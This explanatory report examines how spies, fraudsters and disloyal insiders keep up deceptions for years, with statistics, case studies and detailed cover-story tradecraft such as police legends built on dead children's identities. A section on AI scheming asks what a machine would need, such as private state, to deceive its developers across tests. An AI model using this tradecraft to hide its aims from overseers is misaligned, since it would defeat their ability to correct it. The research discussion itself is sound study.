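# How spies, fraudsters and disloyal insiders keep up a deception for years, and what a machine would need to do the same

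## What sustained deception is and why it is puzzling

Sustained deception means keeping particular people in a false belief over months or years, through many encounters. Spies deceive their employers and neighbors, fraudsters their investors, and disloyal employees their colleagues. Some keep it up for decades. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, began selling secrets to Soviet intelligence in 1979 and continued, with interruptions, until the FBI arrested him in 2001.

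It is not obvious how anyone keeps up a deception for years. Human memory loses details, and people fill the gaps with what usually happens, often without noticing. Human planning is limited too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" to replace the perfectly rational agent of economic theory with one better suited to limited minds. Such an agent relies largely on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that give a usable answer without considering every possibility.

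Suppose a deceiver sees the same colleagues on 250 working days a year for twenty years, or 5,000 days in all, and each day carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a slip that gives everything away. The chance of lasting all twenty years is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 percent. To have even odds, the deceiver would need to cut the daily risk to about one in 7,200. These numbers are invented, and the days are surely not independent, since a story that has survived five years is probably safer than one a week old. Still, people routinely forget names and mislay keys, so they seem unlikely to reach such a low error rate by effort of memory alone.

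So something else presumably lowers the risk. The cover story, a deceiver's false account of who they are or what they are doing, may stay so close to the truth that it contains little to forget. Routine may help, because a person repeating the same sequence of actions makes few new decisions. The deceiver can also have less to remember if an external record, such as a ledger, a file or a program, stores part of the story. Compartmentalization, or keeping pieces of knowledge apart between people or within one mind, may reduce the number of places where the story can break. And the audience may hardly be checking, because people have a truth-default, a tendency to believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion.

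### Lies, secrets and self-deception

The traditional definition of deceiving, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives it, is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Several philosophers object that this leaves out a common case. A person may hold the false belief already, and would have lost it but for something the deceiver did. A repaired definition therefore covers causing someone to have *or continue to have* the false belief, and adds that the deceiver must do it by bringing about evidence. (Operating on someone's brain to make them believe in vampires would not count.)

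The clause about continuing matters most for long deceptions. An intelligence officer's colleagues come to believe he is loyal during his first weeks, perhaps while he still is. He then spends twenty years keeping them from finding out otherwise. "Deceive" is also a success verb, meaning that someone whom nobody believes has only tried to deceive. A sustained deception therefore ends when the audience stops believing it, even if the deceiver keeps lying.

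A single lie requires much less than a sustained deception. The liar makes one statement they believe to be false, which only has to fit what the hearer knows at that moment, and the two may never meet again. In a sustained deception, the deceiver keeps meeting the same people, who have memories of their own. The deceiver therefore faces the problem of consistency, which is making each statement agree with earlier statements, with records and with what others can observe.

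Keeping a secret is harder to distinguish from deception, and philosophers disagree about where the line is. On one view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying, someone who merely hides a truth leaves others ignorant without deceiving them. Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from believing that it is Riga. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, whose account appears in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts deliberate withholding as deception if it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. That test seems about right for long-running cases. A man who never tells his workmates about an old illness is only keeping a secret, but a club treasurer who never mentions that she is emptying the account is also deceiving the members, because they believe the money is there and go on paying their dues.

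In self-deception, the deceiver and the deceived are the same person, whereas sustained deception needs someone who knows the truth while others do not. Someone who repeats a story for years can come to half believe it, so sustained deception may turn partly into self-deception. Half believing the story might even make the deception easier to keep up.

### Withholding, telling and forging

Discussions of long deception often conflate withholding a fact, telling a false story and maintaining false evidence. These three tasks make different demands on memory. Suppose Ruth buys supplies for a hospital, and her brother owns one of the suppliers, which the hospital's rules forbid.

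For the first year nobody asks, and Ruth says nothing. She has little to remember, because she is withholding a fact and hasn't made anything up. But she does need to stay alert to notice when a conversation drifts toward families or surnames.

Then a colleague asks how she found the firm, and Ruth says that she met its owner at a trade fair in Leeds. Now she is telling a false story. She has to remember the fair, the city, the rough date and which colleague heard about them. She has no real memory of the meeting to draw on, so if someone asks how she traveled or who else was there, she has to invent an answer on the spot. If she had really gone to the fair and met somebody else there, she would already know most of the answers.

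In the third year the auditors want to see competing bids. Ruth forges two quotations from rival firms, and does the same every year afterwards. She now has false evidence to maintain, though she can look up the prices instead of remembering them. The forgeries must agree with one another, with the ledger and with whatever the rival firms would tell an auditor who called. By the tenth year the file holds sixteen forgeries, which an auditor could compare in 120 different pairs. Ruth must also remember to forge two more before the next audit. Psychologists call this prospective memory, and it is a different ability from recalling what one said.

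Lying is only one part of deception, which does not require a statement at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying borrows Kant's example of someone who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief. A deceptive statement can also be true. If Ruth answers a question about the supplier with "they've never missed a delivery", and this is true but she intends it to mislead, philosophers call her statement a palter. Palters put little strain on memory, because Ruth can check every word against what really happened.

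### Who the deceivers are, and how anyone knows about them

The best-documented long deceivers fall into three overlapping groups: spies, fraudsters and disloyal insiders. Some spies live under a legend, a full invented biography backed by documents and habits. Others keep their own names and jobs and hide only whom they work for. The most instructive fraudsters for this report are those who run Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money and report it as profit. Insiders misuse access that an organization has given them. Hanssen was both a spy and an insider, and an embezzling accountant is both an insider and a fraudster.

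Spies, fraudsters and disloyal insiders do quite different work to keep up a deception. A spy with an invented past has to lie every time a neighbor asks about his childhood. The operator of a Ponzi scheme has to produce false account statements every month. An insider with a real name and a real job may have to do little more than withhold information, at least until somebody looks at the files.

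Outsiders learn about these people from several kinds of evidence, nearly all of it about deceivers who got caught. Official inquiries are good at reconstructing which checks an organization had and how they failed, because investigators can demand files and question witnesses. But governments usually commission them to explain an embarrassment. Investigators also know the outcome, so warning signs tend to look plainer to them than they did at the time, and in espionage cases much of the detail stays classified. Inquiries also explain the institution better than they explain the deceiver's thinking.

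Court records are useful sources because an opposing side had reason to challenge them. They can confirm dates, payments and documents. But prosecutors prove only what the charges require, and a guilty plea can end a case before most of the evidence becomes public.

Confessions, interviews and memoirs are often the only source for the inner side of a deception, such as what the deceiver rehearsed, wrote down or hoped nobody would ask. These accounts come from practiced liars who have a reputation or a prison sentence to think about and whose memories are no better than anyone else's. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, told the court in 2009 that his fraud had begun in the early 1990s. David Kugel, a former trader at his firm, later pleaded guilty and described helping to fabricate trades from the early 1970s. Since a confession can be wrong by twenty years about when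 a fraud began, its account of how the deceiver felt also deserves some caution.

Researchers can use case databases to learn how long deceptions typically last and what ends them, which no single case can show. But the databases depend on whatever courts and newspapers happened to record, and the start date is often the least reliable entry. Laboratory studies can show cause and effect, because the experimenter knows the truth, assigns people at random to lie or not, and can measure what they remember afterwards. But the experimenter has usually asked for the lies, nobody risks prison, and the lies last only minutes or weeks, so these studies cannot show how twenty years of lying affects memory.

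### Why AI researchers care

AI researchers study sustained deception because they worry about what they call scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue others later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines a schemer more narrowly, as an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later for itself or for other AIs. He estimated a probability of about 25 percent that a model would be a schemer in this sense if it was goal-directed, aware of its own situation, somewhat more capable than humans, and trained with the standard methods of the time.

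Deception by AI is a broader category than scheming. *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* gives the example of a system trained to make money that starts sending fraudulent emails to strangers. Each email can stand alone, and the system need not recognize that it is in training. A schemer would have to keep up a false impression in front of the same developers, test after test. To do so, it might need private state, which human deceivers have naturally. Private state is information that a system keeps from one exchange to the next and does not show to the other party.

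*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) critically compares research on AI scheming with the old search for language in apes. It divides the claim that AI systems scheme into several parts: a system may have goals that diverge from human ones, tend to pursue them on its own initiative, and use subterfuge to hide them. Evidence about human spies and fraudsters is relevant mainly to the subterfuge, and can't show that a machine would have a hidden goal.

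Belrose and Pope (2024) are skeptical that training would produce a schemer. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they argue that training leaves a network with a collection of heuristics, each activated by a particular context. A "goal" is then a label that observers put on the resulting behavior, and the network need not contain anything that keeps a secret aim steady across situations. They add that deep networks amount to ensembles of shallower ones, which could hardly carry out the "chains of if-then reasoning" a schemer would need. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, about 250 times lower than Carlsmith's figure, although the two estimates do not rest on quite the same assumptions.

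More recent measurements may point the same way. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) put each question to a model at least thirty times and split its error into bias, meaning errors in the same direction each time, and variance, the scatter between attempts. A steady deceiver should show up as bias, since it would keep giving the same false account. In the 2025 frontier models they tested, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned. Hägele and colleagues take this as a sign that future AIs are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this technical sense of "incoherence" differs from the word's ordinary meaning.

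The other side replies that humans are like this too. Carlsmith grants that local heuristics and impulses drive much of what people do, such as reaching into the cookie jar before deciding to. Yet many people perform well in roles they do not believe in, and he mentions "spies working in governments they actively despise". *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) states the reply best in general terms: "deviations from instrumental rationality do not imply wholesale instrumental irrationality". The passage is about the pursuit of power, not long deception, but the reasoning looks much the same, since training selects heuristics for their usefulness and hiding something can be useful.

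Skeptics have an answer to this too. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay accepts that human behavior is a reason to consider a possibility, but insists that "you really do need shared causal mechanisms" before anyone can infer much from it about a machine. A skeptic in *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a dialogue from the end of 2023, calls human learning the best argument for lasting inner aims in networks, but still thinks it raises the probability of the hypothesis to a few percent at most. How much we can learn about machines from human deception therefore depends a good deal on the mechanisms behind it, and on how much reasoning spies and embezzlers do to keep their stories straight.

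## How long spies, fraudsters and disloyal insiders last

Most known spies and fraudsters lasted a few months or a few years before being caught. Deceptions of ten years or more are rare. This suggests that most people who attempt a long deception can't keep it up, and that a few of the very long ones may owe much to luck.

### Spies

Some of the best public data cover Americans who spied against the United States. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, analyzed 209 of them, using a database that staff at a Defense Department research center have compiled over three decades from newspapers, biographies and other open sources. Most of the 209 had been convicted of espionage or attempted espionage. Herbig also included people who defected, died or bargained for a lesser charge, if there was clear evidence against them. She grouped the cases by the year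 the spying began, regardless of when the person was arrested.

| Began spying | People | Intercepted before passing anything | Under 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 9% | 20% | 34% | 37% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 39% | 13% | 22% | 26% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 28% | 21% | 33% | 18% |

The share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37 percent to 18 percent. Herbig calls this heartening for counterespionage. Nearly half of those who began spying since 1990 either passed no information or lasted less than a year.

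The decline between the first two groups comes entirely from failed first attempts, which Herbig attributes to young enlisted men who volunteered in the 1980s to make money. Among spies who did pass information, about the same share lasted five years in both groups, 40 percent of the first and 42 percent of the second.

In the most recent group that figure drops to 25 percent, but part of the drop arises because the data end in 2015. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by then, and someone who began in 1995 and was still undiscovered in 2015 is missing from the table. The recent group also contains more leakers, exporters of restricted technology and others outside classic espionage, and a leak may take only a day. Long spying careers may well have become rarer, but we can't tell from the table by how much.

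An earlier edition of the same research gives some reason to think that long careers are discovered late. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, found that one-fifth of 150 known spies had lasted five years or longer. By 2017 the database had grown to 209 people and the share had risen to 27 percent, even though the newest spies had the shortest careers. Changes in coding could explain some of the rise, as could long-running spies who were still unidentified in 2002.

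The table counts only the years of spying, which can be fewer than the years of deception. A man who sells secrets for two years and then hides it from his colleagues for another twenty has deceived them for twenty-two years, but the table would count him as a two-year case.

European figures cover fewer people. *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022), from the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), describes a study of 62 Europeans in publicly known cases between 2010 and 2021. Courts convicted 42 of them. A later FOI study, summarized in Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex*, covers 70 cases in 20 countries, and the agency suspects that many more went unreported. Long careers still happen. A Stockholm court found that two men had worked for Russian military intelligence for nearly ten years, according to Åklagarmyndigheten's *Comment from the prosecutors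 on verdict concerning gross espionage*.

### Employees who steal

Fraud is much more common than espionage, so there are more cases to study. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about occupational fraud, which people commit against the organization they work for. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* draws on 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, down from 18 months in the 2016 edition. Only 5 percent lasted more than five years.

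The duration of a fraud varied with its type and the perpetrator's rank. Theft of cash on hand lasted a median of 9 months, while financial statement fraud, in which someone falsifies the organization's accounts, lasted a median of 24. The median was 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees, 14 for those by managers and 23 for those by owners and executives.

These durations are probably longer than is typical, even for detected frauds. ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and large frauds tend to have lasted longer. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and over $1.1 million for those that ran for more than five years.

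Medians also don't show how much of the total time comes from long cases. The mean is about 18 months if we use the midpoint of each band in ACFE's duration table and guess that frauds in the longest band average seven years. On the same assumptions, the longest 5 percent of frauds account for nearly a quarter of all the months of fraud. Nearly a quarter of such frauds in progress today would therefore last more than five years in total.

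An older study of US financial services, *Insider Threat Study* (2012), found longer durations. Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues worked with CERT, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University. They studied 67 cases of insider fraud from Secret Service files, plus 13 frauds by outsiders for comparison, all from 2005 or later. Each insider had to have used information technology to defraud an American organization, as confirmed by a conviction, a confession or other reliable evidence.

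Cummings and colleagues could work out the main dates for 47 of the insiders. On average, these insiders had worked at their organizations for more than five years before starting to steal, and then stole for almost 32 months before being detected. The organizations took nearly another five months to call in the police. The start dates mark the first *known* thefts, so some of these frauds may have run longer.

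The 32 months is a mean, which a few long cases can pull up, but it is still well above the rough mean of 18 months for ACFE's cases. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the cases were chosen. Cummings and colleagues warn that prosecuted cases may not be typical, because organizations often don't think a small or embarrassing fraud is worth taking to court.

They too found that position mattered. Frauds by managers lasted 33 months on average, and frauds by other employees lasted 18. Among the non-managers, frauds by the six accountants averaged 41 months and those by the fourteen customer service staff averaged 10, but these are small groups. The overall average of 32 months is hard to reconcile with 33 for managers and 18 for everyone else, so the averages presumably come from different subsets of the cases. The ranking is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

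### Do survivors grow safer?

If a fraud's risk of ending were the same every day, a fraud entering its fourth year would be as likely to end within a year as a new one. This can be checked against ACFE's duration table. Of every 100 frauds, 33 ended within six months, 23 in months 7 to 12, 9 in months 13 to 18 and 13 in months 19 to 24. Another 9 ended in the third year, 4 in the fourth and 4 in the fifth, and 5 lasted longer. Dividing the number that ended in each year by the number still running at its start gives these rates:

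| Year of the fraud | Still running at the start | Ended during the year | Share that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 56 | 56% |
| Second | 44 | 22 | 50% |
| Third | 22 | 9 | 41% |
| Fourth | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| Fifth | 9 | 4 | 44% |

The risk that a fraud will end in a given year falls for four years and then rises. The rise may not mean much, since rounding matters when the numbers are this small, and an examiner unsure when a fraud began may well write "five years". But the overall fall is substantial. If 56 percent of the remaining frauds had ended each year, fewer than 2 in 100 would have lasted beyond the fifth year, instead of 5.

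Even the survivors remained at high risk. Spread over 250 working days, a 56 percent annual risk is about one in 300 per day, and a 31 percent annual risk is about one in 670. Both are far higher than the daily risk of one in 7,200 that would give someone an even chance of lasting twenty years.

One explanation for the fall is that deceivers grow safer with time. They get more practice, and colleagues who have trusted them for three years may stop wondering about them. But the same pattern could appear without anyone becoming safer, because the badly placed fraudsters are caught first.

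Suppose that 80 of 100 fraudsters are badly placed and each has a 65 percent chance of detection every year, while the other 20 are well placed and have a 25 percent chance. Nobody's risk changes over time. After one year 43 are still going, then 21, 12, 8 and 5 after each of the next four years. The model is crude, but its results are close to ACFE's figures of 44, 22, 13, 9 and 5. The well-placed group makes up a fifth of the fraudsters at the start and about nine-tenths of those left after five years. Someone who saw only the totals would think that experience had made the survivors safer.

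Independent evidence suggests that placement matters. Executives' frauds last nearly three times as long as those of ordinary employees, and most executives presumably had their authority before they began to steal. Similarly, Herbig and Wiskoff found that spies who passed information were older, better educated and more often civilians than those the authorities intercepted. All but one of the spies recruited by a foreign intelligence service passed information.

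It is harder to show that individual deceivers become less likely to be caught over time. Cummings and colleagues found that frauds lasting 32 months or more did only about 25 percent more damage on average than shorter ones, so the long-running thieves took much less per month. Some may have learned restraint, but others may have been cautious from the first theft. A researcher would need to follow people of the same rank running the same kind of scheme to see whether their risk of being caught still fell from year to year. Placement seems likely to explain much of the fall in risk, though probably not all of it.

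### The uncaught and the famous

All these figures leave out people who were never caught, and some whom employers caught but did not report to the police. In ACFE's survey, organizations referred only 54 percent of cases to the police, so a database built from court files would miss nearly half of these frauds. Of the organizations that made no referral, 35 percent gave fear of bad publicity as a reason.

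Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, found a way to estimate how many frauds at large American companies go undetected. Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest audit firms, collapsed after a scandal at its client Enron broke in late 2001. About a fifth of large listed companies had used Andersen and now had to find new auditors, while journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) looked among them for the next Enron. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

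They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud there was among them. The chance of detecting a fraud in normal times is then

(rate of exposed fraud in other companies) ÷ (rate of exposed fraud in former Andersen clients).

For instance, if fraud came to light at 2 percent of the other companies and 6 percent of the former clients, the normal chance of detection would be one-third. The actual estimates ran from 0.29 to 0.52, depending on what counted as fraud. The best single estimate was 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. Dyck and colleagues infer that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. *Fraud Power Laws* cites estimates that 10 to 22 percent of firms misreport.

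The evidence supports the first assumption, despite Andersen's reputation. On eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, its clients did not look significantly more fraudulent than other companies, and exposed fraud did not differ significantly between the two groups in 2004–2006. The second assumption is surely not quite true, but if some fraud at the former clients stayed hidden, the normal chance of detection is even lower than estimated. A more serious reservation is that these are *alleged* frauds, which companies settled before any court ruled on whether the deception was intentional.

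Deceivers who are never caught may not be the ones who last longest. Some of them must last for years, so any count of known long deceivers is too low. But the data also leave out people who pad one expense claim and then stop. These people may be easier to miss, because a ten-year fraud gives others many more chances to notice something.

Suppose examiners like ACFE's also see only a third of all occupational frauds. This is a stretch, since a company misleading its investors is different from an employee stealing from the company. If none of the unseen frauds lasted more than five years, the share of long frauds would fall from 5 percent to under 2 percent. If all of them lasted longer than that, the share would be about 68 percent. Neither extreme is plausible, but data on caught fraudsters can't narrow the range much.

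Famous cases distort the picture in the opposite direction, because the best-known deceivers lasted much longer than most. The research center behind Herbig's database was created because of one of them, John Walker, a Navy radioman who had been betraying the service for 20 years when he was arrested in 1985. Far fewer people have heard of Brian Orr, a computer engineer who sold two thumb drives of Air Force data to an undercover FBI agent for $5,000.

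This makes it risky to explain long deceptions by studying only long deceivers, an error known as survivorship bias. Even if every famous fraudster had forged documents, that would not be enough to show that forgery kept them going. Fraudsters created false physical documents in 39 percent of all ACFE's cases, most of which were over within a year or so. To show that a habit helps a deception last, researchers would need to find it more often among people who lasted than among similar people who didn't.

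## How a cover story is built so that it can be kept

Changing as little of the truth as possible might help a deception last, because the liar can then answer most questions from real memory. Intelligence officers, police trainers and ordinary liars all recommend some version of this, although a few spies have lived for years under cover stories that were almost entirely false.

Suppose a life story contains forty details that acquaintances might learn, such as a birthplace, a first job and a brother's name. If all forty are invented, there are 780 pairs that could contradict each other. If only four are invented, that number falls to 150, because true details can't conflict with each other. Many of those 150 pairs hardly matter, since an invented birthday has no bearing on a brother's job. A cover story is therefore easier to keep up if it contains few lies and those lies affect few other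 details.

### Masterman's rules for double agents

During the Second World War the British security service, MI5, caught German spies and turned many of them into double agents, who kept reporting to Germany under MI5's control. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian who chaired the committee supervising them, wrote an internal account in 1945 and published it in the early 1970s as *The Double-Cross System*.

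Kirkus Reviews quotes Masterman as saying that a lie will "only be believed if it rests on a firm foundation of previous truth". The agents therefore sent Germany a lot of accurate information, and MI5 saved the important lies until it needed them. Each agent had a case officer, who studied his psychology and coordinated the details of his cover story.

Masterman also wanted an agent to live the life he reported, as far as possible. Say an agent is to tell the Germans that he took a train to a port and counted the ships. If he really makes the trip, he can later describe the weather, the ticket inspector and his lunch from memory, and MI5 has to change only the number of ships.

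Living the life helps the agent remember the story, while the foundation of truth helps convince the audience, because a German officer who has found nineteen reports accurate is less likely to doubt the twentieth. The rules also have drawbacks, since somebody has to make the journeys and give away real information.

The system's success doesn't clearly show whether either rule works, because the British had other advantages. MI5 controlled nearly all the German agents in Britain, so few independent reports could contradict what those agents said, and British codebreakers could read German messages to see which lies had worked. Garbo, the most famous double agent, completely broke the second rule by inventing a network of informants, and he relied on written records to keep track of them.

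### What practiced liars say they do

Untrained people seem to arrive at much the same method. *Exploring Liars' Strategies for Creating Deceptive Reports* (Leins, Fisher and Ross, 2013) describes two small studies, with 35 and 22 participants. Each participant told a true story, and the researchers picked a salient event from it. The participant then lied about that event and explained how they had chosen what to say.

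Participants in two studies were free to make something up, but 67 percent in the first and 86 percent in the second reported something they had really experienced. Most of the details came from recent, frequent and routine parts of their lives. A man hiding where he was on Tuesday evening might describe Thursday's visit to the gym. The only lie he then has to remember is the day, and he can answer almost any question about the gym itself. The gym's entry log would still show that he went on Thursday. The risk that someone checks it is small in a single interview, but it grows if people have years to look.

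Verigin, Meijer and colleagues (2019) surveyed 194 people online for *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*. Each person rated how good they were at getting away with lies, from 1 to 10, and picked the verbal strategies they used from a list. The 68 who rated themselves 8 or higher answered quite differently from the 51 who rated themselves 3 or lower.

| Strategy | Self-rated good liars | Self-rated poor liars |
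|---|---|---|
| Embedding the lie in a truthful story | 65% | 26% |
| Keeping the statement clear and simple | 63% | 39% |
| Telling a plausible story | 63% | 33% |
| Giving details nobody can check | 52% | 24% |
| Reporting from previous experience | 32% | 20% |
| Avoiding details or being vague | 31% | 55% |
| Complete fabrication | 9% | 4% |

The differences for previous experience and complete fabrication could easily be due to chance. The others are larger, but the good liars also ticked more boxes overall (about four each, versus 2.4 for the poor liars), which would widen most of the gaps. Embedding still stands out because its gap is the largest.

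A more serious problem is that Verigin and colleagues did not test whether the "good" liars could fool anyone. These liars mostly reported telling white lies and exaggerations, which may have inflated their opinion of their skill. When asked to describe their strategies in their own words, the groups gave similar answers, except that six poor liars and no good ones said they had no strategy.

Some evidence comes from people with more to lose. Verigin and colleagues cite a study in which criminal offenders named staying close to the truth and not giving away information among their main strategies. They also cite work by Maria Hartwig and others on police interrogations, in which both liars and truth tellers try to control their speech and behavior, but liars do so more. Liars often seem to prefer staying close to the truth, though it is less clear whether this is what makes them successful.

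### Spying under one's own name

Victor Manuel Rocha is an extreme example of this principle. He joined the US State Department in 1981, became ambassador to Bolivia, and secretly worked for Cuba throughout. He told an undercover FBI agent posing as a Cuban contact that he had served Cuba for about forty years. The FBI arrested him in December 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison after he pleaded guilty.

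Rocha's name, education and diplomatic postings were real, so he could talk about almost any day of his career without inventing anything. He hid whom he worked for and feigned his politics. He told the undercover agent that he had created a "legend" of himself as a right-wing person, and acquaintances took him for a staunch conservative.

A false political outlook is probably much easier to remember than a false childhood. Someone who invents a childhood has to give the same facts each time. Rocha could work out an answer whenever he needed one by asking himself what a conservative would say about Cuba, and he knew plenty of real conservatives to copy. Nobody could check his opinions against a certificate, and if he said the wrong thing, people could put it down to a change of mind or a bad mood.

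Soviet intelligence gave its recruits similar advice in the 1930s and 1940s. The former Soviet agent Alexander Foote recounts in *Handbook for Spies* that new recruits dropped their ties to the Communist Party and tried to look respectable.

Many spies have no politics to hide. Herbig found that money was a motive for 28 percent of the Americans who began spying since 1990, and divided loyalties for 22 percent. Someone who spies for money may have to explain a new car, but 68 percent of all the Americans who began spying in that period received no payment, so most had no income from spying to explain.

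Pretending to have a different character can still be hard. Brookings' *Inside the Mind of the Spy* describes agents in terrorist groups who have to appear cruel and intolerant, and look for traces of those traits in themselves. One deeply religious agent had to cheer with the others at footage of people jumping from the World Trade Center. Another compared his life undercover to solitary confinement inside his own skull.

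The strain in these cases seems to come more from controlling emotion and being alone than from remembering a story. Rocha only had to sound conservative among diplomats and businessmen, which was surely easier. But he was partly boasting to a supposed comrade when he described his deception, so we don't really know how much effort it took.

### Inventing a whole person

Russia, like the Soviet Union before it, also sends officers abroad as "illegals", who live under invented identities and have no visible connection to a Russian embassy. An illegal has to replace most of the forty facts, but the KGB and its successors found ways to include some truth in the cover story.

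Albrecht Dittrich, an East German, arrived in the United States in 1978 to work for the KGB. A Soviet officer had found the name Jack Barsky on the grave of a boy who died at ten, and the KGB had obtained the boy's birth certificate. Dittrich used it to get other documents, including a driver's license and a Social Security card. By his own account, he explained his accent by saying that his mother was German.

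He then earned a degree in New York and became a programmer at an insurance company, so more of his legend became true each year. When he arrived at 29, almost his whole past was false, but by the time the FBI approached him in 1997 he had spent nearly nineteen years as Jack Barsky. Colleagues who asked about college or his last job got true answers, and most people ask about those more often than about primary school. The FBI found him through notes that a KGB archivist had smuggled out of Russia, not because a colleague noticed a contradiction.

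In June 2010 the FBI arrested ten Russian agents in the United States. Most had false identities, but two of the younger ones, Anna Chapman and Mikhail Semenko, used their own names. A married couple in Massachusetts lived as the Canadians Donald Heathfield and Tracey Foley. Years earlier, FBI agents had searched the couple's safe-deposit box and found photographic negatives of Foley as a young woman. Someone had cut the manufacturer's name off every negative but one, and that one still showed the name of a Soviet film company. Rocha lived under his real identity, so he had no need to hide where photographs of his youth came from.

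Artem Dultsev and Anna Dultseva made their legend easier to keep by posing as Argentines in a third country, Slovenia. They ran a small technology business and an online art gallery there until the police arrested them in December 2022. Few people in Ljubljana could check their account of an Argentine childhood, and nobody would expect an Argentine to speak perfect Slovene. The couple went to Russia in a prisoner exchange in August 2024, and according to the Kremlin, their two children learned only on the flight to Moscow that they were Russian. The parents had kept up the legend at home too, which left them few places to relax but meant they did not have to switch between two versions of family life.

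### How British police made their legends

British undercover police left a far more detailed account of how to build a legend. The Special Demonstration Squad, a unit of London's Metropolitan Police, infiltrated political groups from 1968 to 2008, and a public inquiry has been publishing evidence about it. Its officers are a difficult test of the principle, because many lived for years under a name that had belonged to someone else.

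According to the Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Tranche 1 interim report* (2023), the unit's first officers had no training, cover story or false documents. They gave a false name if they needed one, dressed more scruffily than usual and sometimes grew their hair. In an opening statement (2021), the inquiry's lawyers said that officers got into many more private meetings once they took on a false identity for a long period and posed as activists. Between 1971 and 1973, the usual tour of duty settled at about four years.

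The Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Formation of the Special Operations Squad* reports that by early 1974 officers routinely looked up the birth and death of a child whose identity they could adopt. The Metropolitan Police's *SDS Tradecraft Manual* explains how they chose the child. Lubbers (2018) identifies Andy Coles as the author of the manual's main guide, which he wrote in 1995 while still undercover among animal rights activists as "Andy Davey".

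Under this system, an officer searched the registers for a boy who had died between the ages of 8 and 14. Infant deaths were too easy to spot, and anyone over 16 would have left welfare records that activists could check. The death had to be unremarkable enough to have stayed out of the newspapers, and the family had to live where the officer's targets were unlikely to meet them. Coles suggested that the officer behave like someone tracing his family tree, because a man who spends all day reading death registers looks odd.

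The officer then prepared his life story. He visited the places outside London that appeared in it, and asked colleagues already in the field to check it for inconsistencies. One officer, known as "Graham Coates", visited the dead boy's birthplace on his own initiative, according to the Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance. Every claim also had to match his documents. Coles warned officers not to boast about driving in a 1984 rally if their license showed they had passed their driving test in 1986.

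Much of the Metropolitan Police manual gives the same advice as Masterman, which is to live the life one reports. An officer who claims to be a plumber should expect somebody to ask him to mend a washing machine, so he needs the tools and the knowledge. He should actually do the job he claims to have, even if not full time. He should also choose attitudes that are already part of his character, because it is "impossible to maintain an unnatural character trait for a long period". Coles gives the example of an officer who claims to be HIV-positive to avoid sexual relationships. Unless he knows someone with the condition, he won't be able to keep up the attitudes that go with it.

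The officer practiced his new identity before meeting his targets. Coles recommended joining something harmless, such as a local conservation group, and using the new name, date of birth and signature at every opportunity until they felt natural. Many officers kept part of their real name to make the new one easier to use. Andy Coles became Andy Davey, and Richard Clark became Rick Gibson. According to an activists' guide that the police kept in the same binder, an undercover agent usually keeps her real first name so that she doesn't forget to answer to it.

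An officer could also avoid inventing a political past by arriving as a newcomer and letting the group educate him. Coles advised against claiming a history of activism in another part of the country. Most officers who tried it got caught out, and he knew of only one who succeeded.

Even a careful legend went largely unused. Coles wrote that after four years about half of his targets knew him only as "Andy Van", from his first name and his job as a van driver. Nobody knew the name or address of the fictitious uncle whose needs were his excuse for missing some weekend demonstrations. He advised releasing personal facts slowly, because people distrust a man who tells them nothing or too much about himself.

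Coles had nearly completed a tour without exposure when he wrote this, so his advice shows what one successful undercover officer thought had worked. There is no comparison group of officers who ignored it. But he also drew on his colleagues' experience, and the manual includes their failures.

### Where the borrowed identities failed

Richard Clark's failure was the most notorious. As "Rick Gibson" he infiltrated the Troops Out Movement, which campaigned for British withdrawal from Northern Ireland, and rose to a national position. He then tried to join a socialist group called Big Flame, whose members grew suspicious because he had so little political background, according to Powerbase's *Rick Gibson (alias)*. Arriving as a newcomer meant he had less to remember, but it also left him without a political past he could point to.

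According to an activist's account in Novara Media's *Spy Cops Inquiry* (2021), Big Flame then told Gibson that it ran security checks on all new members, and asked about his past. He mentioned a relative in the northeast of England, so members went to see her. Her surname was Gibson, but she had never heard of Rick. He kept bluffing. In a pub one evening in 1976, they waited until he went to the bar, then laid "his" birth and death certificates on the table. He disappeared soon afterwards. In a closing statement to the Undercover Policing Inquiry (2023), lawyers for some of the people he had spied on said the episode became a cautionary tale within the unit.

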